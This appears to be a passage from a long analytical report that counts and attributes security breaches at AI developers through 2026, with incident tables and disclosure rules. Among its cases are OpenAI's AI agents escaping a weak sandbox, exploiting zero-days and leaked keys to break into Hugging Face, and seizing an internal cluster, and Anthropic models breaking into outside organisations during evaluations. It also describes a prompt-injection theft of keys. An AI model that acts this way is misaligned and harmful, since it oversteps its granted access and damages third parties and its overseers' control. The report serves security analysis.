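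Under the VERIS rule that whoever left a system open is not the actor, OpenAI's agents were the actor in this case and its weak sandbox was part of the route. The case could also be classed as a mistake by OpenAI. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called this kind of failure "negligence" in an interview with Gallagher, Manson and Robertson. Negligence explains why the agents could get out, but they still had to find their way into another company.

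The comparison is limited because VERIS assumes an outsider with their own plans, whom the police might arrest. Nobody can prosecute or deter a software agent, and only OpenAI could have contained these ones. The most useful entry therefore lists the agents as the actor and OpenAI as the company responsible for them, in a separate category. Calling the attack criminal would imply an intention that nobody had, and calling it a misconfiguration would hide that the agents actively exploited several flaws.

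OpenAI was also a victim. Its agents had legitimate credentials for the package service and used them to gain powers nobody had given them. This resembles the misaligned model that Thiergart and colleagues treat as a form of insider threat. On 19 July, agents took control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and created connections that could have exposed part of it to the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data.

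The attribution is unusually strong because the company responsible admitted it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warned in July that such admissions also advertise how capable a model is, and advised readers to wait for independent corroboration. That was fair at the time, but Hugging Face has since published its own technical timeline, and METR and Redwood have examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI.

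If OpenAI had not traced the attack, this record would list the actor as unknown, and some observers would probably have suspected a state, because the agents exploited several zero-days and RAND associates large stocks of those with strong states. Several zero-days are not a large stock, but this case gives more reason to doubt that methods reveal the attacker than GTG-50020's reuse of a single trick did. The one clue the agents left was their "clumsy behaviors that no human would choose", noted in a Cloud Security Alliance analysis quoted by Gallagher and colleagues. These would help an investigator recognise an AI but not identify who was running it.

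In July Anthropic audited 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfigured third-party test environment. The earliest was in April, and Anthropic had noticed none of them before the audit, so others may still be undiscovered.

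### Three researchers in OpenAI's accounts

The second July break-in, which began with a profile picture, was by Hacktron, a small security company that had been looking for weaknesses at frontier AI companies for a few months. On 23 July its researchers found a bug in how Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum, processed certain image files. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by Mint, they tried to write code to exploit the bug using a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reserved for qualified security professionals, but the code failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had produced code that worked.

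The rest happened on 25 July, according to the timeline in Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). Between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC the team took control of the forum's server, where they could read the tokens that kept users logged in. They found that ChatGPT accepted the same tokens, some of which belonged to OpenAI employees. By 10:00 the team had reported the problem through OpenAI's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws.

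That afternoon, to prove how serious the flaw was, they used an employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to reach the company's main private code repository on GitHub. They proposed adding their team's name to a documentation file, but nobody at OpenAI accepted the change. The team stopped at about 15:30. At 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the team reported the flaw, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side.

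OpenAI said its review found "limited reads" of the repository's metadata and of code changes. The researchers say they did not study or download the source code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. The two statements are compatible, because proposing a change requires some reading. But both sides have reasons to describe the access as small, and no outside investigator has published a check of the logs.

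People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository holds algorithmic secrets but that they do not think it holds model weights. There is no sign that the researchers reached the weights, although this is based on unnamed sources rather than a formal investigation. Anyone who found the same two flaws could have copied the secrets. Hacktron could also have tried other services that employees had connected to their accounts, possibly including Slack and email.

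OpenAI paid $6,500. It later clarified that its programme excluded tests of the forum, and that the reward was for the flaw in its own login system. The break-in was therefore only partly authorised, since the researchers entered the forum's server against the programme's rules. It counts here as an intrusion by researchers, with no known theft. OpenAI has since partnered with Hacktron to find flaws in its systems, according to a banner on Hacktron's press page, *メディア*.

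Both July incidents alarmed OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had taken a quarter of its production engineers off their projects to work on defence, and that they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

### The price of getting in

Most breaches in this record came to light because a victim noticed something or a thief boasted. These accounts seldom show how much effort the attack took. For example, nobody has published how long the hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 spent on the attack, or how many others tried and gave up.

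In Hacktron's test, three people got into OpenAI's private code in July 2026 after about two months of research and spent less than $3,000 on Claude, according to TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026). The often-repeated figure of 72 hours covers only the time from finding the forum bug to reaching the repository. The $3,000 excludes the researchers' wages, which must have been the larger cost. But the same research also uncovered problems at Slack, Meta and other companies, so only part of the total cost should be attributed to the OpenAI break-in.

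On RAND's scale, this effort falls between a lone professional (OC2) and a crime syndicate (OC3). The researchers neither looked for nor reached weights, so the test does not contradict the SL3 estimate for frontier developers in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. But it does show that one leading developer protected its algorithmic secrets less well than SL3 would suggest.

The low price depended partly on luck and skill. The image-processing library's maintainers had fixed the flaw the year before without labelling it a security problem, so the forum was still running an old copy. The attack also depended on OpenAI's login system accepting forum tokens for ChatGPT. Hacktron's researchers were specialists who knew where to look, and they had a version of Claude with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers get. Other attackers may be able to get similar access, since the security firm ThreatDown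 found criminals selling access to such accounts for as little as $800.

A price from July 2026 also goes out of date quickly. Opus 4.8 could not write the attack code, but its successor could within a day of its release. The next model might do it for less, though OpenAI's engineers have been closing the flaws it would look for.

One successful break-in does not show how often such attempts fail. Hacktron studied several companies and became known for the one it breached, and researchers rarely publish their failures. To estimate the odds of a break-in, a developer would need to know how many teams of similar skill tried over the same period, including those that gave up. It could approximate this by hiring several teams, giving each the same budget and deadline, and publishing how many got in.

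The test is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have caught a thief. Hacktron reported the flaw several hours before it opened the employee's Codex account, and it stopped soon after demonstrating its access. A spy would have reported nothing and tried to copy the code slowly enough to look like an employee at work.

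## Is there any confirmed case of a state breaking into an AI developer?

As of 4 December 2026, no company, court or government had publicly confirmed that a state's hackers had broken into a frontier AI developer and reached its AI work. This finding is based on a search of AI companies' threat reports, US government statements, congressional hearings and news coverage. Most of these sources are American, so the search would probably have missed a Western intelligence service's breach of a Chinese developer.

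Two cases come close. In January 2024, Microsoft, which trains its own models, disclosed that a Russian state group called Midnight Blizzard had read some of its staff's email. Microsoft had no evidence at the time that the hackers had reached its AI systems, though it later found that they had accessed some source code. In the other case, someone broke into OpenAI's staff forum in 2023, and the intruder is still unknown.

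### Phishing emails to OpenAI's staff

In the best-documented attempt on a frontier developer, a sender posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help emailed a few OpenAI employees in May 2024, at both their work and personal addresses. This is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to chosen people to trick them into opening a file or giving up a password.

According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the emails carried an attachment named "some problems.zip", which contained a Windows shortcut file. Anyone who opened the shortcut would have seen a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages, while the shortcut would have installed SugarGh0st in the background. SugarGh0st lets an attacker run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy files.

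OpenAI learned of the phishing emails from what it calls a credible source, whose security team had seen them. It then contacted the employees it thought were targets and found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of their work inboxes. OpenAI disclosed the phishing in October 2024 in its report *Influence and cyber operations* and described it as unsuccessful.

That claim is more convincing for the work addresses than for the personal ones, because OpenAI's filters cannot block a message to an employee's private account. For the personal accounts, OpenAI presumably relied on what the employees told it.

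The security firm Proofpoint supplied OpenAI's picture of the email and may have been the source of the tip. In its own *Security Brief*, Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. It did not name the organisation, but the attachment has the same name as the one OpenAI described. The sender asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel", and Proofpoint thought the aim was probably to obtain non-public information about generative AI.

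The evidence that a government was behind the emails is thinner. SugarGh0st is a customised version of an older, widely available program that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use, and researchers at Cisco Talos had found traces of Chinese in earlier versions. Proofpoint said it had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution and could not tie the campaign to a state objective with high confidence. OpenAI called the group a "suspected China-based adversary", which indicates where it probably operates but not who it works for. However, the group had previously targeted political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, which would interest an intelligence service more than a criminal.

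Proofpoint also noted that the emails coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on US plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI. But Proofpoint lists the attachment as first observed that same day, so the sender is very unlikely to have been reacting to the article. The wider policy debate may still have influenced the sender.

The attempt is therefore confirmed, but the link to a state is only suspected. China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of hacking (Bloomberg, 2024). Proofpoint did not consider the malware or the method technically sophisticated, and a capable individual in RAND's second category could have managed both. OpenAI's mail filters blocked these emails, but that is little evidence of how the company would fare against an intelligence service that was seriously trying.

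While investigating, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that used the same servers as the phishing campaign. Their users had asked about known software flaws, sought help with code, and requested variations on a job recruitment message. They were misusing a product that anyone could sign up for, so this part of the case was not a break-in. The same applies to the suspected state groups that Anthropic has caught using Claude.

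*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a later campaign by a group that Proofpoint calls TA419. In February 2026, the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July, it impersonated a former White House official and a former State Department economist, and invited experts to join a fictitious AI policy panel. Later messages carried malware or tried to obtain passwords.

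Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. Fewer than ten people received the emails. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers were trying to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. The case adds to the evidence that state-linked hackers are interested in AI, but it was not an attack on an AI company.

### Workers hired under false names

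North Korea gets IT workers into foreign companies by having them apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. The workers send their wages home to pay for weapons programmes. Employers often send new staff a laptop, so accomplices in the country where the worker claims to live keep these machines in "laptop farms", and the worker controls the laptop from abroad.

A worker hired this way has a genuine login, so any theft of an AI company's files would count as a leak.

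The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that North Korean IT workers had infiltrated in twelve months, and said the number of companies hiring them had grown by 220%, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2026, American authorities searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices in a case involving more than 70 US companies, according to The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026). An FBI official said in July that investigators had found one such worker doing a job for the federal government, according to Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026).

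None of these accounts names an AI developer among the employers. Hundreds of companies were affected and many AI companies employ programmers remotely, so it would be surprising if no AI company, broadly defined, had ever hired a North Korean worker. But this is an inference from the size of the scheme, not a confirmed case.

There is better evidence that North Korea is interested in people seeking jobs in AI. *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* (Lyngaas) reports that the security firm Validin found a fake job-application site that North Korean operatives had built for applicants to major American AI and cryptocurrency companies. Validin thinks the operatives wanted lasting access to applicants' computers before those applicants started work. An employee who later logged in to a company's systems from an infected computer could plausibly give the hackers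 a way in, but the site's existence does not show that anyone has reached an AI company this way.

It is also uncertain how much a false hire would steal. In July 2026, eleven countries warned that North Korean IT workers pose an insider threat and have taken sensitive information as well as cryptocurrency. But the scheme's main purpose is to earn money, and a worker who copies a company's secrets risks losing the salary. The risk to an AI developer would be greater if the worker's managers in Pyongyang realised what the job gave access to.

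### Drone software and chips

The closest case to a state theft of AI technology happened outside the frontier developers. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage operation, which it calls GTG-20006, that used Claude throughout its attacks. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard.

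The hackers mainly attacked government and military targets in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, but they also wanted drone technology. They copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days working out the system's design, and recovered its parts list and details of an unannounced product. Anthropic noted that they were particularly interested in firmware for drone control and AI vision.

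This is strong evidence of a theft, because Anthropic could see the hackers using Claude to extract and organise stolen data. The link to the Russian state is Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic did not name the victims, and a firm that puts AI vision into drones is a borderline AI company. The case is a suspected state intrusion that reached AI work, but it is not evidence about whether anyone has taken a frontier model.

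Suspected state hackers have also targeted chip makers. OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were targeting Taiwan's semiconductor sector and using ChatGPT to help write phishing messages and scripts. OpenAI said their activity was consistent with the needs of Chinese intelligence. This shows that the users were trying to break in, but it doesn't establish that a chip maker lost anything.

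### Claims that spies are already inside

Gladstone AI, an American consultancy that works on AI and national security, warned in April 2025 that the leading labs were "perilously vulnerable to theft by China and its embedded network of spies", according to a Washington Times passage quoted by Legis1. The claim that spies are already in place is much harder to establish than the claim that defences are weak, and the quoted passage names no spy, laboratory or stolen file to support it.

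Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier warning to OpenAI's board was more limited, since it concerned weak defences and not spies already in place.

Congress has heard similar warnings. In June 2026, some witnesses told the House Select Committee on China that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Former officials may know of cases they cannot discuss publicly, so their concern deserves some weight. But AI developers could be among China's main targets even if none of them has lost anything yet.

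The Financial Times reported on the companies' defences on 4 December 2026. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter.

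Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The company said it limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers, and accepted that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats. OpenAI said that protecting its models was a core priority and that it had several layers of defence. The reviewers and the companies therefore agree that a strong state might get in, but neither side said that one had.

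On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights. Alper, who reported the letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, noted that few cases of weight theft were known. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The letters suggest that even a senior member of the committee lacked a full list of attempts, so the public record is probably missing some.

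### Copying a model through its answers

The activity that American officials most often describe as Chinese theft of AI is distillation, which doesn't require a break-in.

A distiller gets much less than a thief who takes the weights. The weights include abilities that nobody has yet asked the model to show, while a distiller learns only from the answers to their own questions and still needs a model to train and the chips to train it on. Engineers inside a company can train a small model on the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the words the larger model chose, which carry less information. The developer can also monitor an outsider's requests and close their accounts.

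In September 2026, the NSA, CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* says that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported distillation campaigns against them.

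Anthropic reportedly counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many of the accounts could have looked like ordinary busy customers. The total is Anthropic's own count and depends on how it decided which accounts belonged together. Anthropic said in its September report that, of the misuse it described, only an illicit distillation case involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes.

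People who call distillation theft have a serious argument. The copiers break the terms of service, deceive developers by running thousands of accounts to avoid detection, and benefit from research that someone else paid for. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a tougher line on China, told Congress in April that China's shortages of capital, talent and semiconductors push it towards illegitimate means. Mahmood (2026) implies that a country in that position cares more about having a cheap way to catch up than about its legal category.

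On the other side, the developer sent the answers itself, for payment or as part of a free service, and still has its model. Developers also commonly use distillation to make small versions of their own models. And they have trained their models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking permission, so it is awkward for them to argue that learning from published or purchased text is stealing.

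In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that China was running industrial-scale campaigns to extract American models, but that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities. His description fits distillation much better than theft of the weights, because a copier who had the weights would have the full capabilities. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) did paraphrase him as saying that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks, which suggests a break-in.

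Counting distillation through ordinary accounts as a break-in would lead developers to the wrong remedy. Stronger network defences would not stop it, but checking who customers are and looking for coordinated accounts might. A distiller who used stolen API keys would still be an intruder, because the account's owner never agreed to let them use it.

It is also unclear whether the Chinese government had any part in these campaigns. The headline of Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, attributes them to China, but the summary beneath it attributes them to AI companies based there. DeepSeek and Moonshot have commercial reasons to copy a better model and would need no instruction from Beijing. In December, China's embassy in Washington responded to the report of hacking at US agencies by saying that China opposes hacking and cracks down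 on it, but that doesn't address the accusation of distillation.

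## Who comes out ahead when the incidents are counted?

The table below counts 25 incidents. It leaves out distillation through ordinary accounts, because nobody entered a closed system, and failed attempts such as the phishing emails to OpenAI's staff. It omits the two dismissals at OpenAI because nobody has said publicly what leaked. It also omits thefts from companies that only use AI, and cases too vague to place, such as the unnamed companies in Wiz's search of GitHub.

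In May 2026 thieves reached the French model developer Mistral AI and OpenAI through poisoned copies of TanStack, a collection of open-source libraries for web applications. According to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), a seller who claimed to belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, asked $25,000 for almost 450 of Mistral's code repositories. Mistral confirmed the theft but said the theft did not affect core repositories or research environments. OpenAI confirmed that the attack compromised two employees' systems and that the thieves took some credentials for its code repositories.

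In the table, "mistake" means staff or their software disclosed the material without anyone breaking in. The last column gives a grade for the breach, then one for the actor. "Confirmed" also covers cases where the responsible party admitted it, and the evaluation vendor's case, where Anthropic watched the thief's activity as it happened.

| Date | Victim | Actor | Route | Most sensitive thing taken | Found by | Evidence: breach / actor |
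|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 | Nvidia | Criminals | Stolen logins | Source code | Nvidia | Confirmed / court |
| May 2022–Dec 2023 | Google | Insider | Own access | Chip and data-centre designs | Google | Court / court |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Unknown | Not public | Staff discussions of new technology | Not public | Confirmed / unknown |
| Mar 2023 | Meta | Insider (approved user) | Licensed download | Model weights | Public posting | Confirmed / inferred |
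| Mar 2023 | OpenAI | Mistake | Software fault | Customers' billing details | Not public | Confirmed / confirmed |
| Jun 2023 | Microsoft | Mistake | Link with too much access | Nothing known | Researchers | Confirmed / confirmed |
| Jan 2024 | Microsoft | State (Russia) | Staff email | Some source code | Microsoft | Confirmed / confirmed |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | Mistake | Open database | Nothing known | Researchers | Reported / reported |
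| 2025 | xAI | Mistake | Key in public code | Nothing known | Researcher | Reported / reported |
| Jul 2025 | xAI | Mistake | Key in public code | Nothing known | Press | Reported / reported |
| Nov 2025 | OpenAI | Unknown | Supplier (Mixpanel) | Customers' contact details | Mixpanel | Confirmed / unknown |
| Dec 2025–Aug 2026 | Evaluation vendor | Criminals | Prompt injection | Keys to several companies' models | Anthropic | Confirmed / confirmed |
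| Mar 2026 | Mercor | Criminals | Supplier's code (LiteLLM) | Internal messages and files | Not public | Confirmed / claimed |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | Mistake | Public file store | Unpublished announcements | Researcher and press | Confirmed / confirmed |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | Mistake | Published package | Claude Code's source | Outsiders | Confirmed / confirmed |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Insiders (contractors) | Flaw and API key | Use of an unreleased model | Outside tip | Confirmed / confirmed |
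| May 2026 | Mistral, OpenAI | Criminals | Supplier's code (TanStack) | Source code | Not public | Confirmed / claimed |
| Jul 2026 | Hugging Face | AI agents (OpenAI's) | Software flaws, leaked keys | Private code and credentials | Hugging Face | Confirmed / confirmed |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI | Researchers | Forum and login flaws | Limited reads of private code | The researchers | Confirmed / confirmed |
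| Oct 2026 | Fireworks AI | Criminals | Internal credentials | Customers' credentials | Fireworks | Confirmed / confirmed |
| Oct 2026 | Fireworks AI | Unknown | Supplier (cloud provider) | Model weights | Fireworks | Confirmed / unknown |
| 2026 | Together AI | Unknown | Key in public code | Customers' prompts | Dragos's test, probably | Confirmed / unknown |
| Oct 2026 | Phala | Unknown | Compromised server | Customers' prompts | Dragos's test, probably | Confirmed / unknown |
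| May–Nov 2026 | Novita | Mistake | Wrong routing | Customers' prompts | Dragos's test, probably | Confirmed / confirmed |
| Undated | Braintrust | Unknown | Not public | Customers' AI keys | Not public | Confirmed / unknown |

Outsiders were the first to notice in 13 of the 25 cases. The victim, or the supplier holding its data, noticed first in seven.

### Four ways to count

The simplest rule counts every incident equally. A stricter rule counts only the incidents whose type of actor is confirmed or established in court, which removes 12 rows.

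The third count includes only frontier AI developers that lost or exposed something of their own. Frontier developers here are the five companies whose heads Ro Khanna asked about stolen weights (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), plus DeepSeek. Including Microsoft would add one incident caused by a mistake and one caused by a state.

The fourth ranks incidents by what was lost. Weights come first, since RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Unpublished designs, source code and research come second, credentials and unauthorised use of models third, and customer data and company plans last. Only the placing of weights first comes from RAND, and the rest of the order is a judgement. The last column below counts the ten incidents in the top two groups.

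| Actor | All incidents | Confirmed actor | Frontier developers | Most sensitive losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Criminals | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Insiders | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| States | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI agents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 13 | 13 | 10 |

Under all four counting rules, states account for at most one incident, and mistakes, criminals and insiders together account for more. The counts are 16 to 1 across all incidents, 10 to 1 among confirmed actors, 10 to 0 among frontier developers and 5 to 1 among the most sensitive losses.

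The order of the other three depends on the count. Mistakes lead every count except the one based on what was lost, where they account for only one case, the loss of Claude Code's source code. Criminals are ahead of insiders across all AI companies, but insiders lead criminals three to one among frontier developers. A developer that reads only the first column would worry about its settings and passwords and underrate the risk from its own staff and contractors.

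The last column is also the least certain. It includes the second Fireworks breach because, according to Inc. Russia (2026), the company's statement of 9 November listed model weights and datasets among the compromised material. Fireworks mainly runs open models, so these were probably versions that its customers had adapted, not a frontier developer's secrets. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, seems to place the loss of unfinished models in the first breach instead. If that is right, criminals stole them and lead the column with three entries. They would gain another if the unconfirmed reports that Mercor lost developers' training methods are true.

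### Choices that change the totals

The totals depend most on whether a supply-chain compromise counts once or once per victim. The TanStack attack has one row, but it hit Mistral, OpenAI and, according to CNews, Guardrails AI, among hundreds of other projects. Giving it three rows would raise the criminals' total from five to seven. The second Fireworks breach spread in the same way. The intruder obtained a key that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given to Fireworks, and then used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. Uber had to notify nearly 150,000 drivers. If Mercor was right to call itself one of thousands of companies affected through LiteLLM, a count by victim would put the attackers in that case far ahead of every other actor in the table.

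Some rows could also be merged. TeamPCP claimed a part in both the LiteLLM and TanStack attacks, so counting by campaign would give criminals four incidents instead of five. The Next Web (2026) argued for a similar merger after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had broken into outside organisations during tests. All three had named the same evaluation partner, Irregular, and the article called this a single point of failure.

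The right way to count incidents depends on the question. A company estimating its own chance of being breached should count victims, because it doesn't matter to the company how many others the same attacker hit. Someone asking who attacks AI companies should count campaigns. Otherwise, one poisoned package with many victims will count for more than all the recorded insiders and spies combined.

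Counting exposures with no known reader affects the ranking almost as much. Four of the eight mistakes are of this kind: Microsoft's link, DeepSeek's database and the two xAI keys. Excluding them leaves four mistakes and puts criminals at the top of the first column.

An insider who works for a state fits two categories. Linwei Ding is the only possible example, and he is counted as an insider because the judge overturned his espionage convictions. If he were counted as a state actor instead, insiders and states would have two incidents each in the full count, and states would tie with criminals among the most sensitive losses. Counting him in both categories would avoid the choice, but the columns would no longer add up to the number of incidents.

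The attack on Hugging Face could also be classified differently. Security executives interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed the humans who built the test environments, and one spoke of "preventable security mistakes". Counting the attack as a mistake would raise that category to nine and remove the row for agents.

If all six unknown actors were states, states would have seven incidents in the full count, more than criminals and one fewer than mistakes, and would lead the most sensitive losses with three. This is an extreme assumption, since the Braintrust and Fireworks thefts look like the work of people who resell AI access. But if only the intruder in OpenAI's staff forum worked for a state, states would tie with criminals and insiders at two of the most sensitive losses each. The record therefore supports a firm conclusion about how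 often states appear, but only a weak one about their share of the serious losses.

The count also depends on how borderline victims are classified. The table leaves out the suspected Russian operation that took a drone's vision software, because its victims were not clearly AI companies. Including it would double the number of state operations in the table.

### Set against breaches in general

Verizon's yearly study offers a check from outside the AI industry. Its 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, a period that ended before most of the incidents in the table happened.

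Verizon attributes 88% of breaches to outsiders and 12% to insiders, including insiders who made honest mistakes. Errors account for nearly 9% of breaches and deliberate misuse of access for just under 4%. Third parties were involved in 48%, up from 30% a year earlier. State-affiliated groups were involved in close to 15% of the breaches by outsiders whose type Verizon knows. Espionage was a motive in 13%, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, which reproduces Verizon's chart values.

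Insiders and mistakes account for 11 of the 25 incidents in the AI record (44%), far above Verizon's 12%. One reason is that researchers and journalists examine famous AI companies closely and publish what they find, while a misaddressed letter at a hospital gets no coverage. The other is that Verizon now collects records in bulk from extortion campaigns. It accepts that this may overrepresent ransomware, which pushes up the share of outsiders.

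The third-party figures are harder to compare because Verizon defines the category broadly. It counts a breach as involving a third party if a supplier lost the data or the login, or if the intruder exploited a flaw in software the victim had bought. About five of the 25 AI incidents involved a supplier's own failure. Under Verizon's definition, Hacktron's route through OpenAI's forum software would be a sixth.

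Percentages for the AI table would suggest more precision than 25 cases can bear. Verizon itself gives no percentages for samples smaller than 30.

Verizon's figure for spying is probably also too low. Verizon describes its data as a convenience sample, which includes a breach only if somebody noticed it and a contributor could share it. It says publicly disclosed cases are more likely to be included and classified ones less likely. This favours ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked, over quiet spying.

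Verizon also treats "unknown" as unmeasured and drops such cases from the relevant sample. Its chart of actors covers 22,345 breaches and attributes 88% of them, or about 19,700, to outsiders, but its breakdown of outsiders by type covers only 16,491. So in roughly 3,000 cases, Verizon knew that an outsider was responsible but not what type. Leaving these cases out is reasonable if they resemble the rest, but spies try harder than extortionists to avoid identification, so they may well be more common among the unidentified.

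The share of breaches with an espionage motive fell from 17% in Verizon's 2025 edition, according to ASIS International, to 13% in 2026, but the number of espionage cases rose. Seventeen percent of the 12,195 breaches in the 2025 edition is at most about 2,100 cases, while 13% of the 18,175 breaches with a known motive in 2026 is about 2,400. The share fell because Verizon recorded much more extortion.

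Espionage's share of breaches also varies widely by industry. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) lists espionage as a motive in 71% of breaches at utilities, 33% in public administration and 16% in the information sector, which covers software and telecoms and is probably the nearest match for AI developers. Across four world regions, the share ranges from 3% to 36%. An AI developer that plans around the overall figure assumes that spies are about as interested in it as in the average company, which is doubtful because governments want its main product.

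### What the public databases were built to record

None of the main public collections of AI incidents could replace the table, because they record other things. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An incident there is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Journalists, users and researchers submit the entries, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025).

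The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists the break-in at Hugging Face as incident 1604, with OpenAI as the developer and deployer of the system that did the harm. It also lists the three break-ins by Anthropic's models. Lapsus$'s theft from Nvidia and Ding's copying of Google's designs don't fit the database's definition of an incident, because no AI system caused the harm. Anyone using the database to find out who breaches AI companies would therefore see AI agents at the top.

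It is still useful for finding omissions. According to one entry, based on a single report, an OpenAI research agent compromised one of the company's own chip-design servers during an evaluation. If that is confirmed as a separate event, the full count would include two incidents caused by AI agents.

Other collections leave out the actor or the victim. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, while the AI Incident Database emphasizes consequences, according to *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025). Software vulnerability databases describe flaws and their fixes, and AIAAIC gathers harms and controversies such as deepfakes and biased algorithms. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) combined these sources and could label 6,639 records, of which 6,297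 came from vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC. A recorded flaw may never have been used in a break-in, so even a large collection can contain few breaches.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the closest independent check on the table's most serious category. It found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it mentioned other breaches, including the intrusion into Microsoft's email. This agrees with the table if the LLaMA incident at Meta counts as a leak by someone allowed to have the files. The Fireworks weights were taken ten months later.

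## Which breaches have to be made public, and which can stay secret?

The *International AI Safety Report* could count only the thefts of model weights that someone had already made public. No general law in the United States or the European Union requires a company to announce that it has lost something valuable. Each disclosure rule covers a particular kind of harm, such as the loss of personal data or damage to shareholders. Many of the reports go to a government office that does not publish them.

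| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | An outsider obtains certain kinds of personal data | The people affected, and often the state's attorney general | 30 days in California; longer or unspecified in some states | Usually |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A security failure affects personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | A data protection regulator; the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the regulator | Only if the company has to tell the people affected |
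| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A listed company judges an incident material to investors | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after that judgement | Yes |
| CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure (not yet in effect) | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom | Only in anonymised form |
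| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Only in an anonymised yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A safety incident involving a frontier model | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not automatically |
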